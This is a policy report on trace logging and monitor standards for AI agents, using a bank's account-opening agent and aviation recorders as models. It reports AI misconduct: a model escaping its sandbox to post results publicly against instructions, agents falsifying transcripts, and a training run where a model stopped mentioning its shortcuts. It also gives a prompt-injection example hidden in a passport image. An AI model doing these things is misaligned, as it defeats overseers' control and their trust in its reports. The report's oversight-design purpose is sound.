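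The public gets much less. The U.S. Code bars the NTSB from releasing any of the audio. The NTSB must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, but only at a public hearing or when most of the other factual reports come out. Another provision restricts what the parties to a lawsuit can obtain.

Pilots still object. The FAA received 114 comments on its 25-hour proposal, and 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Unions feared leaks, and some feared discipline or prosecution. The Teamsters, who represent some pilots, argued that crews would speak less freely, which could itself lead to mishaps. Three people pointed out that a 25-hour recording would include earlier flights unrelated to the accident.

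The FAA replied that its rules bar it from using the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's certificate, and that nobody had reported it misusing one. But it has no control over what an airline does with a recording after getting the recorder back, and it told worried pilots to take that up with the airlines, which does little to reassure pilots whose main worry is their employer.

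Protection from penalties also helps regulators get information. In an earlier rule, the FAA promised not to use voice recordings to impose penalties, to encourage operators to install recorders that the law did not require. Many airlines now run voluntary programmes, known in the US as flight operational quality assurance, that analyse data from routine flights for problems such as unstable approaches. If the FAA has approved a programme, it will not use the data for enforcement except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA under a similar promise. Angle of Attack's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* quotes the regulation, which excludes accidents and crimes from that protection.

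The regulator gives up some chances to punish and in return learns about near misses. The OpenAI team saw something like a near miss in May, when an agent reached the internet. A protected report to an outside body might have reached someone who understood the incident's importance.

### Which agents need a full trace

The FAA's flight recorder requirements depend on an aircraft's size and use. Requirements for AI agents would naturally depend on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. A regulator should judge both by what the agent's passwords and permissions allow, because an agent meant only to tidy a database may also have the access to delete it.

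An agent that drafts meeting notes and cannot send them needs no official trace. One that edits files with good backups needs only its owner's ordinary logs. An agent should leave a full trace of every run if it can send payments, open or refuse accounts, destroy data that has no backup, or pass personal data to outsiders. Some of these actions are harder to reverse than they look. For example, a bank can quickly close a fraudulent account, but it can't undo the loans that somebody has already obtained with it.

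Srikumar and Nguyen also want more monitoring where the stakes are higher, but they would not log every reasoning step and tool call. They cite the cybersecurity practice of logging perhaps one in every 1,000 network packets. Sampling at that rate is fine for spotting trends, but it would probably miss the run an investigator needs. For high-stakes agents, it is better to record every tool call and save money by reading some traces less closely.

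Storing the traces need not be expensive. Suppose the bank handles 5,000 applications a day and each leaves a 3-megabyte trace, mostly the passport image. Six months of traces would total about 2.7 terabytes and cost roughly $60 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Most of the bank's expense would come from securing the records and running a second model over them. Agents that work for days produce much larger traces.

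### A minimum trace, filled in

Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that a shared format should cover which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. Based on the flight rules, the format could also include the result of each request, the warnings, and the state of the controls. In the invented example below, the identity service does not respond and the bank's agent tries to open the account anyway.

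| Time (UTC) | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02.090 | Start of run | Run 48817; names of bank and vendor; versions of agent, model and instructions; permission to open accounts; gateway check on |
| 09:14:02.118 | Input | Links to the application form and passport image |
| 09:14:03.640 | Tool call | Identity check, request 7731 |
| 09:14:33.652 | Tool result | No answer within 30 seconds |
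| 09:14:34.207 | Data access | Credit file: address history and defaults |
| 09:14:36.930 | Model call | Decision to open the account; link to written reasoning, if available |
| 09:14:37.015 | Tool call | Request to open the account |
| 09:14:37.021 | Monitor | Hold, because there is no identity match; alert to compliance desk |
| 09:52:10.400 | Human action | Employee 118 repeats the check (request 7790), gets a match and lifts the hold |
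| 09:52:11.063 | Tool result | New account number |
| 09:52:11.070 | End of run | Count of entries: 11 |

Someone looking only at the bank's finished accounts would see a customer with a valid identity check. The trace also shows that the agent tried to skip the check, a fault the bank needs to fix. An investigator could find the attempt without the model's reasoning, which vendors may refuse to share.

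The entry for employee 118 matters as much as the agent's entries. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a hiring service run by the city of Barcelona, using about 497,000 records of candidates matched with vacancies. Staff chose keywords, searched a commercial platform and picked a shortlist, but no one recorded the keywords, the staff's reasons or which candidates the platform had left out. The audit could measure unequal outcomes, such as lower shortlisting rates for women in mid-salary jobs, but it could not inspect the search and selection steps. For the same reason, the bank has to keep the traces of applicants it refuses as well as those it accepts.

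About 24% of the Barcelona records also lacked the candidate's gender. Auditors need sensitive data such as gender to find discrimination, but a designer concerned about privacy would leave it out. The bank could keep this data in a separate file and let an auditor link it to the traces when checking for bias.

### Time stamps and tampering

The bank, the vendor and the identity service each have their own clock, and an error of a few seconds could make it look as if the account opened before the match came back. They should all synchronise their clocks to a common standard and use the same request numbers so that an investigator can match their logs. The flight rules address the same problem with a signal for matching the voice recording to the data.

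A standard way to make tampering visible is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one character of the text changes. If the entries are r₁, r₂ and so on, each one gets the fingerprint

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

so that it depends on all the entries before it. Changing "no answer" to "match" in the fourth entry would alter that fingerprint and every later one. The bank could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every few minutes. The outside body learns nothing about the customers, but the bank can no longer rewrite earlier entries undetected.

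A hash chain does not prevent anyone from writing a false entry. Agents in OpenAI's July tests falsified parts of some transcripts, so the gateway should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it. A hash chain also can't reveal a tool call that bypassed the gateway. To find such a call, an investigator would compare the bank's log with the identity service's own list of requests.

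### How long to keep it

How long records should be kept depends on how long harm takes to surface. Anthropic didn't discover its model's April break-in until July. A victim of identity theft might not learn of a false account until a lender turns her down a year later.

It makes sense to keep the outline of the trace longer than its contents. The outline (times, tool calls, results, holds) contains little personal data if it uses reference numbers instead of names. US banks must already keep customers' identifying information for five years after an account closes, and they could keep the outline for the same period. The form, credit file and written reasoning are more sensitive, and a year seems a reasonable starting point for them. The trace should link to the passport copy the bank already holds, to avoid creating a second copy that could be stolen.

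Deleting a document must not break the hash chain, so the chain can contain a fingerprint of each document, mixed with a secret random number, instead of the document itself. If the number were left out, someone could guess a customer's birth date and check the guess against the fingerprint. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes both the document and the number.

Alaska's lost recording is a reason to make preservation automatic. An alert, a customer complaint or an investigator's request should suspend deletion of the affected traces without an employee having to act. After an accident that ends a flight, US airlines must keep the data for at least 60 days, or longer if investigators ask.

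### Who may read what, and when

Srikumar and Nguyen want privacy protections in the trace format from the start, including rules on access. Aviation offers a useful principle, which is that access widens after a serious event. Applied to the bank, it might look like this:

| Reader | What they may read | When |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | The whole trace | During every run |
| The monitor's staff | The suspect run, without names | After an alert |
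| The bank's compliance staff | The whole trace of a run | To resolve an alert or complaint |
| The vendor | Tool calls and errors, without customer data | To repair a fault |
| The customer | Entries about her own application | On request |
| The regulator | Numbers of runs, holds and gaps in the log | Every quarter |
| An independent investigator | All records at all the firms involved | After a reportable event |
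| The public | The investigator's report, with relevant extracts | At the end of the investigation |

The law has to define reportable events in advance, or the bank will decide what is serious. US aviation rules have such a list, and it includes landing on a taxiway even if nobody gets hurt. A list for agents could include skipping a required check, using a password without permission, altering a log and causing losses above a set sum. In the example above, the gateway stopped the agent from skipping a check. Such near misses belong in a protected programme, since fully investigating every hold would overwhelm any investigator.

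Employee 118 has much the same worry as the pilots. To address it, the rules could go further than the FAA's and forbid the bank to use traces to rate or discipline individual employees, except for deliberate wrongdoing. The bank would lose a useful way of spotting careless staff. But employees who expect punishment for every mistaken release may stop releasing holds, and honest customers would have to wait.

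### What EU law already asks

The EU's AI Act contains parts of this specification for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the Act sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification. Articles 19 and 26 require both providers (firms that develop a system or put their name on it) and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

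Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must monitor the system. If the system presents a serious risk, the deployer must suspend its use and notify the authorities. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems.

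These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that an agent is not necessarily high-risk. The bank's agent probably is high-risk if it uses the credit file to judge the applicant's creditworthiness, but probably isn't if it only confirms her identity. This distinction is odd, since either version could open an account in a stranger's name.

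The provider and the deployer do the monitoring under these articles. Authorities can ask for logs, but none of the articles requires live monitoring by an outside party. A state that wanted this would have to add the requirement, though it could build on the Act's logs.

There is also no accepted standard for the format of these records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has published draft conventions for naming model calls and tool calls, which by default leave out the text of prompts and answers. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a standard, numbered 24970, for logging by AI systems. Common names would let one monitor read traces from several vendors. The state would still have to specify permissions, reading rights and retention, probably sector by sector.

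### Where aviation is a poor guide

A flight recorder records a flight without assessing it or intervening in it. It is useful because people notice a crash and then look for the recorder. An agent's failures can be harder to notice, since a fraudulent account looks like any other. People who read an agent's traces only after someone reports an accident will therefore miss most of its failures. The airlines' voluntary programmes are a closer model because their analysts examine flights that ended normally, though still only after the fact.

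Aviation is also small. The FAA's 23,273 aircraft have known owners, and none can legally fly without a certificate, whereas almost anyone can start one agent or a thousand. Inspectors could never check every agent's log, so they would have to concentrate on the banks, vendors and gateways that many agents pass through. Altitude also means the same thing in every cockpit, but two banks' agents may use the word "verified" for different checks.

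Traces will therefore need a reader that works continuously and can handle records that vary from firm to firm. In the sample run, a simple gateway rule was enough to hold the account. But if the passport had been a good forgery, the identity service would have returned a match, and every entry in the trace would have looked normal.

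## Setting how well the monitor must perform

The gateway's identity rule is easy to test because it either works or it doesn't. A monitor that has to judge whether an ordinary-looking application uses a forged passport will sometimes miss a forgery or stop an honest customer. A state that buys or requires such a monitor has to decide how often each mistake may happen and how much it will pay to make mistakes rarer.

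### Five measures

The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Delay is the time between an action and its flag or, for a monitor that blocks actions, the time the action waits. Running cost covers the monitor's computing and the people who review its flags.

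A seller can make a monitor look excellent on any one measure by letting it do badly on another. Flagging everything gives a detection rate of 100%, flagging nothing avoids all false alarms, and flagging only the most blatant cases gives high precision. A check that runs overnight can be cheap and accurate, but it catches an improper payment only after the money has gone.

Most monitors give each action a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, so a buyer needs all five figures measured at the same threshold. To compare two bids, a state could ask each seller for their monitor's detection rate at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

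### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose fifty banks like the one in the example each handle 5,000 applications a day, with about four tool calls per application. Together, their agents take about 1,000,000 actions a day. Suppose also that 10 of these actions are harmful, and that the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions, but it also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Only 9 of its 1,009 flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%. If each false alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for about a dozen people. At $40 an hour, this costs roughly $1.2 million a year.

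In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Precision therefore depends on both the monitor and how common harmful actions are. If a seller tested this monitor on cases of which half were harmful, its precision would be 99.9%. The seller could truthfully advertise that figure, but it would be almost useless to the banks. A tender that asks for precision has to specify the share of harmful actions to use in the calculation.

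Reviewers may also need more than five minutes per flag. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer of the bank's agent may need to know enough about banking to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one. They compare the work with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones, and 71% of analysts in security operations centres report burnout.

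The usual remedy is a second, more expensive check that reads only the actions the first one flags. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, about 8.6 true flags and 20 false ones remain each day. Precision rises to 30%, and reviewing the remaining flags takes under two and a half hours. Because the second check reads only about 1,009 actions a day, it could cost a hundred times as much per action as the first and still add only about 10% to the computing bill.

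The second check does lose some catches, about 164 a year. In exchange it saves roughly 82 hours of review a day, or about $7,300 for each catch it gives up. That is a good trade if a fraudulent account costs less than $7,300, and a bad one for an agent that can send million-dollar payments. (It may cost less than it seems even there, since people who read a thousand flags a day, nearly all of them harmless, would probably have missed some of those cases anyway.)

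A buyer should question the 2% most. The second check would have to keep only 2% of the first check's false flags, and those are the harmless actions that are hardest to recognize as harmless. If it kept 30% instead, review would take about 26 hours a day.

### What to count

A detection rate counts every harmful action equally. Suppose nine of the day's ten harmful actions cost $1,000 each and the tenth costs $91,000. A monitor that catches only the nine cheaper ones has a detection rate of 90% but could prevent at most 9% of the harm. The break-even test used the share of harm prevented, r, so a state cannot substitute the detection rate for r. It should ask for a separate detection rate for each kind of harm, starting with the most expensive.

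Some harm is hard to recognise from a single action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, escaped, and submitted the results to a public project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Coding agents routinely submit code to GitHub, so a monitor might have found nothing wrong unless it also saw the instruction and the escape. OpenAI now has a monitor that reads the whole run. Even a whole run is too short to reveal the bank's skewed refusals, so the tender would have to specify something like how large a gap in refusal rates between districts the monitor must detect within a month.

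Coverage, the share of actions the monitor reads, also matters. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions it reads but reads only 80% of all actions, it catches about 72% of harmful actions at best, assuming they are spread evenly. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six claims that outside evaluators should test when a developer monitors its own agents. The first is about coverage, and the second is that the monitors would detect a rogue agent.

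Nobody can measure a monitor's detection rate by watching ordinary traffic alone. In the fifty-bank example, about 999,000 actions go unflagged each day and one of them is harmful, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. Measuring detection therefore requires many cases already known to be harmful, either recorded incidents or invented ones. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 such cases could have a true detection rate from about 83% to 94%. The same 90% rate on 1,000 cases narrows the range to about 88% to 92%. False alarms are much easier to measure, since nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless.

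### Measured cost and accuracy

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which do a related task. They read users' requests to its model Claude and Claude's answers, and block help with, for example, chemical weapons, but they don't judge tool calls. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, reports that a prototype refused too many harmless requests. The improved first version reduced the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor, reports that these two drawbacks limited where Anthropic could use the first version.

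Anthropic first made the system more accurate with a classifier that read each request together with its answer. This more than halved the successful attempts but increased computing by 50%. Anthropic then put a lighter check in front of the classifier, called a probe, which is a small program that looks for suspicious patterns in the signals inside the model. The model has to compute those signals anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computing.

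*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the combination needs a fortieth of the computing that the heavier classifier needs alone. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. In a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the combination refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness.

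This is very encouraging about cost but less so about false alarms. At a rate of 0.05%, a monitor checking a million harmless actions a day would still wrongly stop 500 of them. The two-stage monitor in the fifty-bank example has a final false alarm rate of 0.002%, 25 times lower, which would mean 20 false alarms a day. Tool calls may be easier to judge than conversations, but a state should treat that figure as a target, not a forecast.

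An independent supplier may also be unable to match the 1% overhead. A probe needs the model's internal signals, which normally only the vendor can read. Without access, the supplier would have to use a separate small model for the first check, and the overhead would probably be between 1% and the earlier 23.7%. The vendors' advantage may grow as they find more uses for probes. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming the scoring of its task.

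OpenAI monitors its own agents in a similar way. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the monitor read tool calls and reasoning only after a session had ended, then passed suspicious cases to people. By October the company had four automated layers in front of its human responders: probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it also audits current internal traffic. It needs the audits as well because tests on known cases give a detection rate only for failures that somebody has already thought of.

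In the July post, OpenAI describes replaying a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with the new monitor and other safeguards in place. Together, these caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage because it timed out. A tender should grade a miss by what the action could have done, so that a monitor doesn't score better because a missed action happened to fail. A replay also doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so repeating the same test can give a different result.

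*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers spent three weeks examining OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps. Nearly all the other figures here come from companies that measured their own monitors. They are useful for setting a tender's requirements, but a bidder should have to reproduce its figures on cases that someone else chose.

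### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's written reasoning can be the clearest evidence in a trace. In one of OpenAI's runs, the model wrote that it was trying to bypass a security check, so nobody had to infer this from its commands. If the bank's agent writes "the identity check failed but I will open the account anyway", even a cheap monitor will catch it.

But the reasoning is a reliable guide only if training has not taught the model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest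 shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned about 89 of them. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, it took 126 by the end and mentioned about 80. A monitor that relied only on the model's reasoning would have recorded a fall of about a tenth, while the actual number rose by about a quarter.

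In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. But this is a single small experiment, and cheating on training tasks is quite different from opening accounts for strangers. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the experiment as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

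Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not exist yet. A state can't assume that because one model's reasoning was good evidence, the next model's will be too.

Buyers should use the agent's reasoning where it is available but not depend on it. A tender could ask for two detection rates, one with the reasoning and one from actions alone, and set a minimum for each. The gap between them is roughly how much detection the buyer would lose if the reasoning stopped being informative. The agent's vendor should have to disclose whether any training penalty applied to the reasoning, and the monitor's supplier should measure both rates again whenever the vendor changes the model. Rao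 and colleagues list how often to monitor and how much of the work people should check among the unsettled questions.

### Whether a different model helps

Developers often build monitors from their own models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn observe. If the agent doesn't notice that a passport photograph has been altered, a monitor that runs on the same model may well miss it too. An agency could therefore require a monitor from another company's family of models, though the evidence supports this less strongly than one might hope.

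Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two good models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. If they instead agree 80% of the time, their similarity is about 0.42, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means complete agreement.

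Goel and colleagues then had models judge other models' answers, and found that the judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. The earlier *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to prefer their own summaries of news articles, and that the preference grew stronger when the researchers trained them to recognise their own writing. Both results are reasons not to let a model grade the work of models from its own family.

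However, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying from a different company therefore helps somewhat, but probably least among the strongest models, which buyers would most like to use.

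These experiments used exam questions, summaries and job applications, and models that are now old. They didn't test whether a monitor detects harmful tool calls. A state would do better to measure how often two monitors miss the same actions than to write a rule about brands. Suppose the vendor's monitor and a second monitor each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses were unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions would get past both. If the second monitor misses 60% of what the first one misses, 6% would get past both.

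When a vendor's monitor is already running, the buyer should ask what share of its misses the independent monitor would catch. A slightly weaker monitor that misses different cases can easily be more useful than a stronger one that misses the same cases as the vendor's. If the independent monitor will replace the vendor's, its own detection rate matters more, and requiring a different model family could mean paying for a worse monitor. Using different kinds of check may add more variety than using models from different developers. For example, the gateway rule for identity checks uses no language model that could be fooled. Anthropic also found that its probe and its external classifier each caught things the other missed.

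### Alerting or blocking

The same flag can alert a person or hold the action, and the better choice depends on precision and on what each mistake costs. Let q be the precision, L the extra loss that a hold prevents compared with an alert, and C the cost of holding a harmless action. Holding is better when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C, which means when

q > C / (C + L)

Suppose that holding an honest application for an hour costs the bank $10 in lost business, and that a fraudulent account costs $2,000 if it stays open until somebody deals with the alert. Holding flagged applications then saves money if the monitor's precision is above 0.5%, which even the single-stage monitor achieves, although 99 of every 100 flags it raises are wrong. If the bank takes two days to release an application and the cost rises to $60, the required precision rises to 2.9% and the single-stage monitor fails.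 The bank's staffing therefore matters as much as the monitor's accuracy, so a tender for a blocking monitor should limit how long a hold may last. A monitor that refuses applications outright, with no one reviewing its decisions, would need far higher precision.

Long runs are harder to monitor because false alarms add up. If an agent takes 200 actions and the monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per action, it will stop about 18% of harmless runs at least once. A company that pays for an agent to work overnight won't tolerate that for long. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards for long-running models deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less. When its monitor pauses a session, the user can review what happened and let the model continue.

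That arrangement is reasonable for research staff, but the user is also the person who most wants the job finished. For an independent monitor of high-stakes actions, someone who has nothing to gain from the job should lift the hold. At the bank, that could be employee 118 on the compliance desk, as long as she doesn't report to whoever is responsible for opening more accounts.

An alert is enough when the action can be undone and someone will read the alert before the damage grows. It would not have helped the company that lost its database in nine seconds. A limit on delay should cover slow checks as well as the average, for instance by requiring that 99% of checks finish within two seconds. The bank's run in the sample trace already took 35 seconds, mostly waiting for the identity service, so its customers would hardly notice two more. The tender must also specify what happens when the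 monitor is down. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year, and a high-stakes agent should stop during those hours.

### Figures a tender could state

The minimum figures in the table below are illustrative. They don't come from any standard or experiment, and a state should replace them after a trial. They assume that 10 actions in a million are harmful and that each flag takes five minutes to review. The permitted false alarm rate rises with the stakes, because it makes sense to accept more false alarms when a miss would do serious harm. The high-stakes limit of 0.05% matches what Anthropic achieved with its classifiers, and the caps on extra computing roughly follow the range it reported.

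| Illustrative requirement | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Edits files that have good backups | Issues small refunds that the firm can reclaim | Opens accounts or sends large payments |
| Response to a flag | Alert | Alert, with a hold for repeated flags | Hold before the action takes effect |
| Detection rate for the most serious harms, at least | 50% | 80% | 95% |
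| Detection rate from actions alone, at least | No minimum | 60% | 85% |
| False alarm rate after all checks, at most | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Resulting precision | 4.8% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Resulting review time per million actions | 9 hours | 26 hours | 42 hours |
| Delay, at most | One day | Five minutes for 95% of flags | Two seconds for 99% of checks |
| Extra computing, at most | 1% | 5% | 25% |
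| If the monitor fails | Agent continues | Agent continues for up to an hour, and the monitor reads the traces later | Agent stops |

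## Getting access when the vendor controls the agent

A monitor can meet the figures in a tender only if it has access to the actions it must evaluate. For the bank's agent, three companies may have to cooperate to provide that access. The bank controls its account system, the software vendor controls the agent's instructions and tools, and the model company controls the model and its written reasoning. A banking regulator can order the bank to cooperate, but it may have no authority over the other two.

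AI developers already give outside assessors some access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they typically do this under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. These arrangements are for time-limited assessments, but a live monitor needs a continuous feed.

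### What the monitor needs and why vendors refuse

The most useful thing a vendor can offer is a hook on tool calls, a point in the agent's software where the agent pauses before making a call, sends the proposed call to the monitor and waits for a reply. Vendors have good reason to worry about delays and outages. If each check takes up to two seconds, the bank's four calls could add eight seconds to an application, which hardly matters, but an agent that makes 200 calls could be delayed by almost seven minutes. If the monitor's server goes down, customers will see a broken agent and blame the vendor. Both risks are smaller if the hook covers only calls that change something or send data out. The contract can also limit the monitor to three replies (allow, hold or refuse), so that an outsider can never rewrite what the agent does.

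Full traces can expose trade secrets. Many vendors build on the same few models, so a vendor's instructions to the model may be most of what distinguishes its product. A monitor can usually work without the text of those instructions. It needs to know when they change, which a fingerprint of the text would reveal, and it can request the wording after an alert. Traces also contain customers' data, which the vendor may have promised the bank to keep confidential. The bank can authorise the transfer, and the monitor can receive reference numbers instead of names wherever names don't matter.

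Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the penetration testers they hire to attack their systems. For the most sensitive material, they suggest that a few auditors read it on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or that an AI system summarise it. Reading on site suits an investigation, but not a monitor that handles 5,000 applications a day. A summary is only as reliable as the person or system that writes it. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, proposed a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), under which AI systems would summarise their own intermediate steps. An agent that skipped the identity check might leave that out of its summary, so a monitor should receive the actual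 tool calls and accept summaries only of the rest.

Model companies guard written reasoning more closely. Anyone who collects enough of a model's answers, especially with the reasoning behind them, can train a cheaper model to imitate it, a practice called distillation. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The bank's agent alone would produce reasoning for about 1.8 million applications a year. A contract can forbid the monitor's supplier from training on this material, but the model company would struggle to prove a breach. A safer arrangement is for the monitor to read the reasoning on the model company's own servers and send out one score per run, which is far too little to train on.

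Letting outsiders read an agent's reasoning could also make that reasoning less honest. If regulators punished vendors for what their agents wrote, vendors would be tempted to train the models to make their reasoning look innocent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report describes a small training run in which a penalty was accidentally applied to the written reasoning, and the model mentioned a shrinking share of its shortcuts. A monitor should therefore use the reasoning to find suspect actions, but any penalty should depend on the actions.

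Monitors go out of date when the agent changes, so their suppliers need notice of updates. Vendors answer that security fixes can't wait and that not every change matters. The trade association ACT asked GSA for a risk-based standard instead of absolute wording about "material change" (*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology*, 2026). GSA's March draft would have required vendors to make a reasonable effort to provide a new model 30 days before withdrawing the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. It would also have required them to report, within seven days, any change they found had weakened the safeguards.

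Seven days is too long for the bank, whose agent would process 35,000 applications in that time. The monitor would detect the new version at its first run from the version numbers in the trace. The vendor could then release an urgent fix at once, and the monitor could hold more of the new version's actions until somebody had tested it. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) argues that private buyers should copy GSA's final clause, which combines notice with access to the successor model and buyer-run tests.

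Vendors probably object most to letting someone else pause the agent, because they are responsible for the product. An outside monitor's false alarms could make a vendor miss the 99.9% availability it promised the bank. It would be fair to exclude the monitor's pauses from the availability calculation and to send the vendor a log of them, so that it can dispute the mistaken ones.

### Four access arrangements

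There are four main ways to connect a monitor, and they make very different demands on the vendor.

| Arrangement | What the monitor sees | What it misses | Cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway outside the vendor's platform | Calls to the bank's systems and their results | Reasoning, and tools that run on the vendor's servers | A change of settings and a slight delay |
| Required interface | Every call the vendor reports | Calls the vendor leaves out and, usually, reasoning | Building and maintaining the hooks, and revealing some of the product's design |
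| Monitor inside the vendor's secure environment | Calls, reasoning and perhaps the model's internal signals | The bank's other records, and runs the vendor withholds | Computing, staff time and a security review of outside code |
| Delayed or sampled traces | Patterns across many runs | The chance to stop anything and, with sampling, most rare harm | Preparing and sending files |

To use a **gateway**, the bank moves the password for its account system from the agent to the gateway. Suppose a fraudster then uploads a passport photograph with hidden text instructing the agent to treat the identity check as passed. The misled agent sends the gateway a request to open the account. The gateway copies the request to the monitor, which finds no identity match among the earlier calls and replies "hold". The account stays closed, although nobody yet knows why the agent skipped the check. The monitor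 also has no record of any code the agent ran on the vendor's servers.

With a **required interface**, a law or a large buyer makes every vendor provide the same hooks and trace format. The vendor's software then reports all the agent's calls to the monitor, including those that run on the vendor's own servers. The monitor still holds the account, but it might also detect that the agent had tried to upload the customer's credit file to a website. Once there is an accepted format to require, one monitor could serve many vendors' agents. But the vendor writes the reporting software, and if a bug drops some calls, the remaining trace may look complete. The bank's logs can expose a missing call only if it reached the bank.

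A monitor **inside the vendor's secure environment** runs in a protected area of a processor, where even the server's owner cannot read its memory. The processor signs a statement identifying the program, so the supplier can check that nobody has altered it. The vendor feeds in the whole trace and gets back only a score and a short alert. This monitor might read the agent's note that "the photograph says the check has passed" and recognise an attack. With access to the model's internal signals, it could also use the probes that cut Anthropic's overhead to about 1%. Sealing the program also protects the supplier by preventing the vendor from studying the monitor and tuning its agent to get past it. But the vendor can still switch the server off or feed the monitor only some of the runs.

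The US government already uses a monitor that runs in a protected place, but that protection is not enough. Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security agencies, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene. Customers' secrets are therefore safe from the monitor's maker, but a high score has no effect unless the government reads it and acts.

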